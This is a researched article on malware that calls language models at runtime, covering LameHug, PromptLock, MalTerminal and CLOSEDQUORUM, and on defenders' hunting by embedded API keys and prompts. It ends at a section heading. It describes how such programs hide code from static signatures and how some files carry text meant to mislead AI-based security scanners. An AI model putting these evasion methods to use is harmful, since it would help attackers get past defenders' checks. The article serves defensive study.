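# MalTerminal and SentinelLABS's case that LLM-enabled malware is a new category

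## Malware that calls a language model, and the research presented in September 2025

LLM-enabled malware is malicious software that calls a large language model (LLM) while it runs and depends on the response to do its work. An LLM, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, takes in text and returns text, including working program code. Unlike ordinary malware, whose file already contains its instructions, LLM-enabled malware carries a description of what its author wants, and a model generates some of the code or commands while the program runs. This is usually called runtime generation.

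Malware that calls a language model became publicly known in the summer of 2025. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported a program that stole documents using commands it got from a model. In August, the security company ESET reported ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, which got its scripts from a model. In September, researchers at SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, presented a program they called MalTerminal, which appeared to be older than both. It uses GPT-4 to produce either ransomware or a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the machine.

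The definition excludes much of the software that people call "AI malware", such as malicious programs that a model wrote but that never contact a model when they run. Such malware may be quicker to produce, but on the victim's machine it runs like any other program. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) draws much the same distinction. In 2024 the group had seen attackers use models for technical support, and in 2025 it first found malware that used a model during execution.

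Two borderline programs fall outside the definition. FruitShell, which Google's analysts include in their table of malware with AI features, contains instructions meant to mislead AI-based security tools that might inspect the file, but it does not need a model's response. Akamai, an internet security company, mentions SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators used OpenAI's service for command and control, the channel through which malware on a victim's machine receives commands. SesameOp passed messages through OpenAI's servers but did not depend on anything a model wrote.

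### How a program uses a hosted model

Programs can use the same language models that people use in a chat window. They do so through an application programming interface (API), in practice a web address that accepts requests from programs. A developer opens an account with a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and receives an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer and lets a program use the provider's models. The provider bills the program's usage to that account.

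The program also needs a prompt, or instruction to the model. A prompt stored as text inside the program is called an embedded prompt. The program sends the provider a request containing the prompt, the model's name and the key. The provider checks the key, runs the model on its own computers and returns the model's text. LLM-enabled malware then executes that text as code or commands, usually without anyone reading it first, whereas a customer-service application would show it to a user.

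This arrangement has drawbacks for the attacker. If the provider cancels the key, the program can't get the code that the model was supposed to write. The model may also refuse the request or return faulty code. And the program needs access to the key and the prompt, which are usually stored in the file.

Calling a model is attractive to malware authors because it can hide code from static signatures, which are patterns in a file's contents, such as a run of bytes from a known encryption routine. If a model writes the encryption routine on the victim's machine, those bytes are not in the file when a scanner examines it. This advantage is limited because the program that sends the prompt is still a fixed file and can have a signature of its own. Behavioural detection recognises malware by what it does on a machine, such as encrypting a whole folder of documents, so it does not depend on who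 wrote the code.

Analysts looking for unknown malware use somewhat different tools from those that block malware on one computer. A YARA rule is a written pattern for finding files that contain given strings or structures. Analysts most often search VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files. Running a new rule over files already there is called a retrohunt. A file's presence on VirusTotal shows only that someone uploaded it. The uploader may have been a victim, a researcher or the program's author, and confusion about this has affected more than one story about LLM-enabled malware.

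### LameHug

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. According to The Hacker News (2025), the senders had used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials. Each email carried a compressed archive that looked like a PDF and contained a Windows program written in Python. CERT-UA named the program LameHug, and Google tracks it as PromptSteal. SSSCIP, the state communications service to which CERT-UA belongs, described the targets as the security and defence sector and linked the attack "with moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services (*APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, 2025).

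LameHug used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It reached the model through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts openly available models and runs them for customers. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, analyzed samples and described how the program worked. LameHug stored its prompts in an encoded form that hid them from a casual glance. It used one prompt to request commands that would record the computer's hardware, running processes, network settings and user accounts, and another to request commands that would copy Office, PDF and text files from the user's document, download and desktop folders into a single folder. The model returned the commands and the program immediately ran them. Conventional code in the file then sent the collected material to the attackers, using a method that differed between versions.

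Some versions posed as AI image generators and did generate images. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* shows that the visible part of the program took the user's description of a picture and fetched the picture from Hugging Face, while a separate background process queried the language model and carried out the instructions in its reply. Traffic to an AI platform would be unlikely to look suspicious coming from an apparent image generator.

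Simonovich counted about 270 Hugging Face tokens, the platform's term for API keys, in use by the malware, but he did not call them stolen. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which gave no count, judged that they were "likely" stolen. A plausible reason for using so many is that the malware needs only one key that the platform has not yet cancelled.

Researchers disagree somewhat over how seriously to take LameHug. Google's analysts wrote in November 2025 that it was the first malware they had observed querying a language model in live operations. Simonovich judged it a proof-of-concept test by APT28, because the code was simple, the attackers had barely hidden their use of an AI service, and the existence of several versions suggested experimentation. Both assessments fit if LameHug was a trial run on real targets, which it could have been. The emails went to real officials and the program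 was built to steal real documents, so it was not a proof of concept in the strict sense of a program that demonstrates a technique without attacking anyone. Google's analysts also saw newer samples with added obfuscation and a different command-and-control method, which suggests that the group thought the tool worth keeping.

The model's contribution is less clear. The commands it returned used standard Windows utilities to list a computer's contents and settings, and a competent programmer could have typed them into the file in a few minutes. The prompts were also fixed, so the model was not choosing new goals for each victim. As far as one can tell from the samples, the main benefit to the attackers was that the file did not contain the commands.

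### PromptLock

ESET (2025) announced PromptLock on 27 August as the first AI-powered ransomware. Its researchers had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal. They told WeLiveSecurity (2025), the company's news site, that the program contained fixed prompts from which a model produced short Lua scripts. The scripts listed the files on a machine, inspected them, copied out selected data and encrypted files. A function for destroying files seemed to be planned but missing. Dongaonkar writes in *AI Meets Ransomware* that PromptLock carries requests in ordinary language instead of the ready-made malicious routines found in conventional ransomware.

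Unlike LameHug, PromptLock used a local model. The model, gpt-oss-20b, is open-weight, meaning that OpenAI has published its parameters and anyone may download and run it. The malware reached it through Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own hardware. No provider can cancel an account for a local model, and the file needs no commercial API key, though it still contains prompts. The lack of a key limits any search method that relies on keys, and this was already public knowledge when SentinelLABS presented its own method.

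PromptLock turned out to be a university prototype. *Ransomware 3.0*, an academic study, describes a research prototype that closely resembles the PromptLock samples, as ESET noted in a 3 September update to its report after the researchers contacted it. *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, published by NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, identifies PromptLock as the work of the school's own researchers and the doctoral candidate Md Raz as lead author of the paper. It adds that ESET had at first mistaken PromptLock for an active threat. That is a little unfair to ESET, which had not known who made PromptLock but had already described it as a proof of concept in its announcement of 27 August. The headline about the first AI-powered ransomware spread more widely than that qualification.

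By early September 2025 there were two well-known specimens, one that had been sent to real targets and one that had come from a laboratory. Laboratory specimens make up a much larger share of later counts. In 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, checked 405 samples of AI-enabled malware against its records and found 12 of them on customers' machines.

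### The talk at LABScon

SentinelLABS presented its research at LABScon 2025, a three-day security conference that it hosts. The speakers were Alex Delamotte, a threat researcher with a background in researching cybercrime and state-sponsored hacking, and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an AI researcher who had helped start OpenAI's first programme for evaluating the cyber capabilities of its models. A companion post by the two speakers and Vitaly Kamluk appeared the same month, listed in SentinelOne's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly in Cybersecurity* (2025) as *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*. SentinelOne sells products that detect malware, so it has a commercial interest in the news that malware is changing, as do ESET, Cato Networks and most others who publish on the subject.

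The researchers made three claims, which do not stand or fall together.

Sources disagree about which LLM-enabled malware came first. The companion post describes MalTerminal as "likely" the earliest finding, in a passage that The Hacker News (2025) quotes, and bases the dating on an outdated OpenAI web address in the program. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro also hedge in *LABScon25 Replay*, calling it "potentially" the earliest known. Paganini (2025) drops the hedge in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* and calls it "the earliest known". Simonovich, however, wrote that LameHug "is being documented as" the first known malware to build in a language model. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods, still described LameHug as the first known malware to integrate AI directly into its attack workflow in April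 2026, seven months after the talk. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as malware. MalTerminal may well be the older code, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it against a victim, so someone who reserves the word "malware" for programs with victims, or at least intended ones, can still put LameHug first.

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro argue that LLM-enabled malware has an inherent weakness, because its developers tend to leave API keys and prompts in the file, where a search can find them. The team searched a year of VirusTotal uploads, using YARA rules for the distinctive formats of providers' keys and a separate search for text structured like a prompt. They found MalTerminal, among other things. Whatever its age or importance, MalTerminal is evidence that the method can find a program researchers did not know about. It does not show how well the method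 works in general, and one limit is that some malware, such as PromptLock, contains no commercial key to find.

The broadest claim is that these programs form a new category of threat. The companion post calls the use of language models in malware "a qualitative shift in adversary tradecraft". *LLM Malware In the Wild* (Delamotte, 2025), the abstract for the talk, gives three reasons. Static signatures fail because the malicious logic appears only at runtime. Network traffic becomes harder to inspect because a malicious request to a model provider looks the same as a legitimate one. And writing prompts becomes a skill in which attackers and defenders compete.

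The abstract and the post differ in tone. In the abstract, Delamotte promises "fully-weaponised binaries and scripts" and several malware families that use commercial models for work such as writing phishing emails, sorting victims and producing code on the infected device. The post's closing passage, which Paganini reproduces, describes the use of LLM-enabled malware as "still limited and largely experimental". The post is the safer guide to what the team thought it had found, because it is later and fuller, and an abstract has to attract an audience. Its wording also makes the claim of a new category look odd, since the team was announcing a shift in how attackers work based on programs that, except for LameHug, few attackers were known to have used.

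## How MalTerminal works and how old it is

MalTerminal.exe is a Python program compiled into a single Windows file that includes the software needed to run it. When someone starts it, a menu offers ransomware or a reverse shell. The program then sends a stored prompt to GPT-4, which returns Python code for the chosen attack, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. The ransomware code is meant to lock a computer's files with a key that only the attacker holds, and the reverse shell code is meant to open a connection from the computer to the attacker.

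GPT-4 can write the same routine in many ways, so two runs with the same menu choice can produce different code. Underhill (2025) points out in *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* that this variation makes signatures much less useful against the output. It also means that some runs may not produce working code.

### Who the menu is for

LameHug ran on Ukrainian officials' computers, so it didn't ask the user anything about the attack. MalTerminal asks its user to choose between two attacks, which a victim is unlikely to do, so the user must be the attacker or someone simulating one. MalTerminal therefore looks more like a malware generator, a tool that produces malicious code on request, than an implant, software that an attacker leaves on a victim's machine.

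If the operator runs MalTerminal on their own computer and sends the generated code to a victim, the victim's machine never contacts OpenAI. The victim receives AI-written malware in an ordinary file that a scanner can examine, while the API key and the prompt stay with the attacker. Runtime generation hides code from the victim's security software only if MalTerminal runs on the victim's machine. This is possible because the compiled file doesn't need Python installed. But an attacker who can start programs and choose menu options on someone else's computer already has most of what a reverse shell provides.

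Neither TechRadar nor Underhill explains whether MalTerminal immediately runs the code it receives from GPT-4 or gives it to the operator.

### The scripts and FalconShield

The researchers found several Python scripts along with the Windows executable. Paganini lists testAPI.py and TestMal2.py, which offer an operator the same kind of menu. The Hacker News describes some of the scripts as functionally identical to the executable.

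Two more files, TestMal3.py and Defe.py, contain a defensive tool called FalconShield. It checks a Python file for certain patterns and asks a GPT model whether the file is malicious. If the answer is yes, the model also writes a "malware analysis" report. Paganini calls these scanners "brittle".

Underhill writes that the same person apparently made FalconShield and the generator. The file names support this, since the generator is TestMal2.py and FalconShield, which looks for malware, is TestMal3.py. They look like successive experiments by someone testing what GPT could do to write malware and to detect it. A student or a security researcher might well produce such a set.

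*AI Malware*, by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, goes further and calls MalTerminal "almost certainly non-hostile experimentation", because a built-in feature assesses the generated payload and writes an analysis of it. The Hacker News gives a slightly different account, in which FalconShield is a separate tool that examines whatever Python file the user gives it. A separate scanner is weaker evidence of good intentions, since an attacker might want one to check whether new code looks suspicious. But an attacker would need only the verdict, while the written report would mainly interest a defender or someone preparing a demonstration. MalTerminal was therefore probably non-hostile, though "almost certainly" seems too strong.

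### "In the wild"

The SentinelLABS researchers found no evidence that anyone had deployed MalTerminal, and acknowledged that it might be a proof of concept or a tool for red teams, who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. Yet the recording of their talk is titled *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*. Security researchers normally use "in the wild" for malware that attackers have used against real targets. That description fits LameHug, which the talk also covered, but MalTerminal was in the wild only in the looser sense that the file was circulating outside its author's computer.

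Some press coverage blurred this distinction. Underhill writes that the researchers called MalTerminal the first known AI-powered malware "found in the wild", and that it shows adversaries experimenting with attacks "in real-world contexts". Later in the article, he describes such threats as mostly experimental. TechRadar's headline says hackers are already using GPT-4, but the summary below it reports no evidence of deployment.

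A file's presence on VirusTotal is weak evidence that it was used in an attack, and MalTerminal may well be among the large majority of samples that Unit 42 never saw on a customer's machine.

### The November 2023 date

The companion post dates MalTerminal by a single clue, an outdated OpenAI web address in the program. According to the post, OpenAI deprecated this "chat completions API endpoint", meaning it announced the endpoint's retirement, in early November 2023. The researchers inferred that MalTerminal was written before then.

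TechRadar's statement that OpenAI's chat completions endpoint was "killed off" in late 2023 is wrong. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which lists everything the company has retired or plans to retire, has an entry for 6 November 2023, but it covers only two versions of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI also lists the chat completions endpoint there as the recommended replacement for a different endpoint that it was closing. The chat completions endpoint was still in service on 30 July 2026, when OpenAI's *Changelog* included it in an announcement of price cuts.

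OpenAI's Python library, a package of ready-made code that many programs use to contact OpenAI, did change that week. According to Microsoft's *Migrating to the OpenAI Python API library 1.x*, anyone who installed the library from 6 November 2023 onward got version 1.x by default, and programs written for version 0.28.1 needed changes to work with it. Version 1.x no longer supported the old command for requesting a chat completion, `openai.ChatCompletion`. The date fits and the name is nearly the same as the endpoint's, so the researchers probably meant this command, or confused the two.

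If the clue is the web address, it sets no latest date for MalTerminal, because a programmer could have put the same address in a new program in 2026. If the clue is the old library command, it favours a date before November 2023, because after that the command gave an error in fresh installs of the library.

Even so, programmers kept using the old command. One user got the error while running a course example, and their post in *Error Example Guidelines / Tactics1*, a thread on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI, shows that the error message explained how to go back to version 0.28. In *Error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another programmer who had used the old command to call GPT-4 found that it worked again with an older version of the library. The forum's index dates that thread to 13 November 2024, a year after the supposed cut-off.

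MalTerminal's author could have done the same. They might have copied the command from a tutorial, reused an old project, or asked a language model to write the program. Models that learned from older code often reproduce outdated commands. In any of these cases, the clue would indicate the age of the code's source, not of MalTerminal. A compiled program can also carry its own copy of the old library, so it would keep working regardless of what OpenAI later offered for download.

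The earliest possible date is firmer, because a program that calls GPT-4 could not have worked before OpenAI offered the model through its API. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but developers had to request access at first, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. All existing paying customers got access on 6 July, according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023). If the researchers' cut-off is right, the author wrote MalTerminal sometime in a span of about eight months, or four if they had to wait for general access.

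2023 remains the best single guess for when MalTerminal was written, but 2024 is quite possible. Recorded Future lists it under "2023 to 2024", which fits the evidence better than a November cut-off. The version of the OpenAI library in the compiled file, if it contains one, would help date it. So would the date the file was first uploaded to VirusTotal, which is the latest it could have been written. Neither The Hacker News nor Paganini reports either detail.

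### Earliest in what sense

MalTerminal could be older than LameHug and PromptLock even if it was written after 2023. Alibaba released the model that LameHug uses in November 2024, and OpenAI released PromptLock's model in August 2025. Neither program can be older than its model, at least in the form analysts found. MalTerminal is therefore older than both if its author finished it by the autumn of 2024, which is likely even on a sceptical view of the library clue.

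BlackMamba is a harder case for the researchers. The security company HYAS (2023) published this proof of concept on 7 March 2023, a week before OpenAI released GPT-4. BlackMamba is a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. Its file contained only harmless code. According to *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025), the program requested the missing functions from OpenAI's API while running, added them to itself and kept them only in memory, so they never appeared in a file. Dark Reading covered BlackMamba the next day in *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023).

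BlackMamba meets the definition of LLM-enabled malware at least as well as MalTerminal does, and it did not need an operator to pick from a menu. ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* describes even earlier work by CyberArk Labs, another security company's research team, on malware that would periodically request new modules from ChatGPT.

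If BlackMamba doesn't count because it was a demonstration never used in an attack, MalTerminal probably doesn't count either, which would make LameHug the earliest.

In September 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, released CAIRN, a toolkit for finding and classifying what it calls AI-integrated malware. Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, reports that Talos has applied it to malware going back to July 2025, when CERT-UA reported LameHug, "the earliest known sample". A narrow definition does not explain this starting point, because Fetterman (2026), in *Introducing CAIRN*, defines the field broadly enough to include malware that merely targets or exploits AI systems. But Markovic is describing a program found "in the wild", so older code that nobody had used in an attack would not contradict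 him.

Much of the dispute disappears once the dates of writing, publication and first use are separate:

| Program | Written | Made public | Sent to real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMamba | By early March 2023 | 7 March 2023, by its makers | No, a demonstration |
| MalTerminal | March 2023 at the earliest, probably by late 2024 | September 2025 | No evidence |
| LameHug | Between November 2024 and July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | July 2025 |
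| PromptLock | August 2025, in the form ESET found | 27 August 2025 | No, a university prototype |

MalTerminal is not the earliest in any of the three date columns. BlackMamba was written and published before it, and LameHug is the first of the four with known targets. MalTerminal may still be the oldest specimen that outside analysts discovered, rather than one its makers announced. The companion post's phrase "the earliest finding" could just about be read that way. Recorded Future counts four "first-ever" reports about AI malware between July and November 2025, including MalTerminal's, and complains that security vendors make stronger claims than anyone can independently verify. Recorded Future is itself a vendor, but its complaint is justified in MalTerminal's case.

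## Hunting by API keys and prompts

The hunting method that Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro presented depends on malware authors' habit of storing API keys and prompts in the file. An author could have the program fetch them when it runs, but storing them is easier. Analysts can search for keys and prompts without knowing what the malware looks like, because both have recognisable forms.

### Searching for keys

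Most of an API key is random, but providers add fixed parts. BoostSecurity's *AI Service Detector*, the documentation for a tool that finds exposed keys, lists several. Anthropic's ordinary keys begin with `sk-ant-api03-` and Hugging Face's with `hf_`. OpenAI's keys begin with `sk-` and also contain `T3BlbkFJ`, which is "OpenAI" in Base64.

Base64 is a way of writing any data with 64 common characters (capital letters, small letters, digits and two symbols). A computer stores each letter of "OpenAI" as eight bits. A Base64 encoder takes three letters at a time and cuts their 24 bits into four groups of six. Six bits can represent 64 different values, so each group corresponds to one of the 64 characters:

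| Letters | Eight bits per letter | The same bits in sixes | Values | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ope | 01001111 01110000 01100101 | 010011 110111 000001 100101 | 19, 55, 1, 37 | T3Bl |
| nAI | 01101110 01000001 01001001 | 011011 100100 000101 001001 | 27, 36, 5, 9 | bkFJ |

This string almost never turns up by accident. In random Base64 text, the chance of finding it at any given position is 1 in 64⁸, or about 1 in 280 trillion. A YARA rule can be stricter and match the full format of OpenAI's older keys, which BoostSecurity and GitGuardian's *OpenAI API Key* both give as `sk-`, 20 letters or digits, the fixed string, and 20 more letters or digits.

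A rule like this is very good at finding text formatted like an OpenAI key, but a match doesn't show that the key works, that the program uses it or that the program is malicious. The rule also finds keys only from the providers it was written for. The rule Delamotte describes in her abstract is for OpenAI and Anthropic keys, so it would not match the Hugging Face tokens that Simonovich counted in LameHug.

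### Searching for prompts

Prompts tend to resemble one another, although they share no fixed string to search for. Many give the model a role, describe a task and specify the form of the answer. Such passages stand out in a compiled program, where most readable text is error messages, file names and function names.

The SentinelLABS team searched files for text with this kind of structure and used small LLM classifiers to judge whether it was malicious. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* describes the result as a score, which would let analysts start with the most suspicious prompts. A small model uses little enough compute to run on many passages. Judging a prompt is also easier than judging compiled code, because whoever wrote the prompt had to explain in ordinary language what the program should do.

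The prompt search found much more than MalTerminal. Paganini lists an agent that searches for information about people, an assistant for penetration testers (who break into systems with the owner's permission), a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in code and another that inserts them. He also quotes the companion post, which mentions prompts for generating shellcode (small pieces of machine code that attackers run after exploiting a flaw) and "a multitude of WormGPT copycats". WormGPT is a chatbot that sellers on criminal forums advertise as having no content filter.

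Many of these programs are offensive tools but not malware. Penetration testers and criminals may ask a model for the same thing, so a classifier based only on prompts can't distinguish between them. It can flag a program as worth examining, but an analyst then has to work out who wrote it and why. Nobody has done that with certainty for MalTerminal.

### A year of VirusTotal uploads

The rule for API keys matched more than 7,000 files, containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had exposed a key by mistake, according to Paganini. A developer can easily do this by adding a chatbot to a phone app and storing the key inside the app, where everyone who downloads it also gets the key.

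The published totals don't include the number of malicious files. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 7,000 were LLM-enabled malware. An analyst who opened the files in random order would go through about 700 for each one found. An API key is therefore a poor reason to suspect any particular file, but searching for keys narrows VirusTotal's collection to a few thousand files, few enough for slower tests.

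A later paper, *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026), gives a better idea of what these files are. Fishbein ran a retrohunt for the keys of about a dozen AI providers and found 647 different keys in 659 files. At least 65% of the files were Android apps, and about 62% of the keys were for Google's Gemini models. Her totals are much smaller than SentinelLABS's, perhaps because her search covered a shorter period, but she doesn't say what period it covered.

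A few of Fishbein's files were malicious, including three copies of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, and a backdoor called SolarMarker. She doesn't describe any of them as using a language model. So malware can contain an AI key without being LLM-enabled, which makes it another source of false leads besides the developers' mistakes.

Looking at files with several keys was one way to narrow the results. Cyber Security News explains that malware may carry spare keys, as LameHug apparently did. But Fishbein found a pirated Italian dictionary app with 37 keys for three providers. She also found a Windows program with keys for OpenAI and two other companies, and thought someone had more likely stolen them from a developer's computer than put them there for the program to use. Several keys are a reason to examine a file sooner, but they are weak evidence of malware.

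### What the search produced

Delamotte promised several malware families in her abstract, but the only new malware the team named was MalTerminal and its related scripts, since other organisations had already reported LameHug and PromptLock. She also promised statistics on how common such malware was, but the published figures cover only files with API keys.

Paganini calls the combination of key and prompt searches "highly effective", but neither he nor SentinelOne's summary of the talk gives the error rates needed to judge that. The most useful would be the share of flagged files that were malicious and the share of LLM-enabled malware that the searches catch. The second would be hard to estimate in general because nobody has a complete list of such malware, but the team could have reported how the searches did on samples that were already public.

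The classifier's error rates matter because harmless files are so common. In the invented case of ten malicious files among 7,000, suppose a classifier catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 149 files, of which 140 would be harmless. The analyst would then open about 17 files for each malicious one found, instead of 700. With a false alarm rate of 20%, the analyst would open about 156.

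Even a correct find may matter little in practice. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) attributes most AI-related samples to researchers, security tests and programs that only use an AI company's name. Seven of the 12 samples on customers' machines were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a model probably helped to write. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model when it runs. However, its records from customers' machines end in June 2025, a month before CERT-UA received the LameHug emails, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers have used LLM-enabled malware since.

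### Cancelling keys

An API key in a file can also help disable the malware, because revoking it stops every copy that depends on it from accessing the model. The provider only has to revoke the key once and needs no access to the victims' machines, whereas a static signature has to reach each computer before the malware does.

Fishbein's results suggest that keys in public files don't last long. She tested each key without sending any prompts, and about 99.5% no longer worked. The three that still worked were Gemini keys from recently uploaded Android apps. She infers that providers probably search VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke them automatically. If so, LLM-enabled malware could stop working soon after anyone uploads a copy.

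The evidence for automatic revocation is suggestive at best. Fishbein also notes that many of the files were old, and developers replace old keys for ordinary reasons. One would expect a high share of dead keys in an old collection even if no provider had ever looked at VirusTotal. Uploading files with new keys and measuring how long the keys keep working would be more informative.

Even quick revocation has limits. Someone has to find the file first. Code the model has already written keeps running, and files that code has encrypted stay encrypted. If the attacker stole the key, revoking it may also interrupt service for the customer who owns it.

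Attackers can also replace keys. Okta, which sells login systems, studied a criminal trade in AI keys and session tokens, the credentials that keep a user logged in. Much of the supply comes from malware that steals passwords and other secrets. Unit 42 describes a separate grey market in which resellers pass customers' requests on to commercial models and sell access anonymously. The customer's credential comes from the reseller, so the AI provider may have no individual key to cancel. An attacker with a new key can send out a new version of the malware, but copies already on victims' machines will not work again unless they can fetch the key.

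Malware that depends on a hosted model may do nothing when analysts run it in a lab after its API key stops working. They can still read the prompt, but they can no longer see what the model would have returned.

### Malware that carries no key

A search for keys would miss other programs besides PromptLock. Fishbein compares five programs, two of which have not yet been mentioned. PromptFlux uses a Gemini model to rewrite its own source code so that later copies look different. QuietVault steals developers' login tokens and then uses an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets.

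| Malware | How it reaches a model | Provider key in the file, according to Fishbein |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | OpenAI's API | Yes |
| PromptFlux | Google's API | Yes |
| LameHug | Hugging Face's API | None observed |
| PromptLock | A model on the infected machine | None needed |
| QuietVault | The victim's own AI tool | None needed |

Splunk's analysis of LameHug, which Fishbein relies on, conflicts with Simonovich's count of about 270 tokens, though the two may have examined different versions. A search for every provider's keys could find two or three of the five programs, depending on who is right. A rule limited to OpenAI and Anthropic keys would find only MalTerminal. Five programs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that hard-coded keys are far from universal.

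Malware that runs a model locally is the clearest gap in this method, though so far a fairly small one. Unit 42 reports in another article that attackers still have considerable trouble getting local models to work in a victim's environment or building them into malware. Fishbein notes that PromptLock was limited by the victim's hardware. Searching for prompts also still applies to malware of this kind.

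Defenders can also look for misuse at the AI provider, regardless of what the malware file contains. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations place marked documents among their real ones. Each marked document contains a hidden identifier, for example in invisible characters or in the choice of words. If malware sends the document to a participating AI service, a filter detects the identifier and blocks the request before it reaches the model.

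The identifiers survived ordinary copying and clean-up in every test. The best version, which combined hidden characters with deliberate word choice, survived 97% of attempts to remove it, but a badly chosen combination survived none. The filter produced no false alarms. In a simulated attack modelled on PromptLock, the filter blocked the malware while it was still inspecting files, before it had encrypted any.

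This would help against malware that sends stolen documents to a hosted model, but it would do little against the three main programs in the SentinelLABS talk. MalTerminal and LameHug send fixed prompts that don't need to include the victim's documents. PromptLock, in the form ESET found, uses a local model, so its requests never pass through a provider's filter.

### CAIRN

Cisco Talos's CAIRN, released a year after the SentinelLABS talk, is the main successor to its method. It treats keys and prompts as two clues among many. Fetterman calls these clues "cognitive artifacts", any traces that the use of AI leaves in a program. They include the web addresses of model providers, the names of AI programming libraries and text addressed to AI tools that might inspect the file.

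CAIRN uses only metadata, here meaning information that others have already extracted from a file, such as its readable text, its behaviour in a test environment and the labels antivirus products gave it. Analysts don't have to download or run the malware, which makes searching a large collection quicker and safer. However, CAIRN can only use what the earlier analysis recorded.

Up to 24 filters select files for closer study. One matches addresses such as `api.openai.com`, which a program may contain even if it has no API key. Another detects software that runs models locally, including Ollama, and so covers part of the gap that PromptLock exposed. A third matches the format in which models call other programs, but only when it appears with attack-related terms.

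CAIRN then applies YARA rules in three tiers. The first shows only that a file contains traces of AI. The second matches combinations that suggest the program uses AI for an attack, such as a provider's address together with a known command-and-control method. The third identifies named malware families from confirmed characteristics.

Broader filters catch more malware but also more harmless software. Every ordinary program that contacts OpenAI could pass the first tier, so the problem SentinelLABS had with leaked keys returns on a larger scale. The third tier recognises only malware families that analysts have already studied, so detecting unknown malware depends almost entirely on how well the second tier separates attacks from ordinary use.

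CAIRN also links files that share features such as a provider or an uploader, which can show how techniques spread. Markovic reports that Talos traced one piece of text, meant to stop AI tools from analysing a file, to a red team instructor. The same trick appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. Searching for API keys would not have revealed that connection.

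### CLOSEDQUORUM

The first find Talos published from CAIRN was CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows implant meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how the program queries up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google Gemini) for its next step. Ordinary malware of this kind would get its instructions from a server the attacker controls.

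Each of the four models chooses an action from a short fixed list, which includes stealing data, injecting code into another program and making the implant survive a restart. CLOSEDQUORUM carries out the action with the most votes. According to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), DeepSeek has the deciding vote in a tie. If a model refuses or a provider is unavailable, the remaining models can still vote. If all four fail, CLOSEDQUORUM waits and tries again.

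Talos called it the first publicly documented Windows implant to leave this part of an attack to models. Like MalTerminal, it has no confirmed victims. Traces in the file led Talos to the developer's posts on forums for trading stolen payment cards, so the evidence of criminal intent is better than for MalTerminal. But the publicly distributed version contained placeholders instead of API keys, and Talos never observed a complete run. Its account of the voting comes from reading the program's code.

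A search for valid keys alone might find a working version of the malware but would probably miss the public version, which has placeholders instead, even though the two are essentially the same program. Development versions show that the developer inserted real keys when building a copy, so a key belongs to one copy, although the voting system and the rest of the design can be the same in all of them. Revoking the keys in one copy would not affect any copy with different keys.

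Other traces are harder to leave out, because the program has to contact the providers and send a prompt somehow. Fetterman writes that attackers leave such markers "inevitably". The missing keys show that this claim is too strong for any single marker, but it is reasonable for the markers as a group.

Even so, Talos doesn't recommend relying on these traces to protect a computer, because blocking the providers' addresses would also block legitimate software. Decipher quotes Talos's advice to watch for combinations of behaviour instead. Many legitimate programs contact one of these AI services, but few contact several while also reading the part of Windows that holds login credentials.

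## Is LLM-enabled malware a new category?

People use "AI malware" to mean several different things, and the SentinelLABS researchers began by separating them. Paganini lists five ways attackers use models: fake AI tools as lures, attacks on applications that contain a model, malware that a model wrote and a person refined, models as a "hacking sidekick" for phishing or coding, and models embedded in malware. The researchers reserve the new category for malware with an embedded model. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, narrow it further to malware that uses a model "as a core operational component".

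This is a sensible way to sort programs, but programs can share a design without posing a new kind of threat. The companion post, as quoted by The Hacker News, makes the stronger claim of a "qualitative shift in adversary tradecraft". That claim is true only if the design gives attackers something they didn't have before. The main advantages the researchers suggest are that static signatures miss code that isn't in the file, and that requests to a model look like ordinary traffic.

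### Code that isn't in the file

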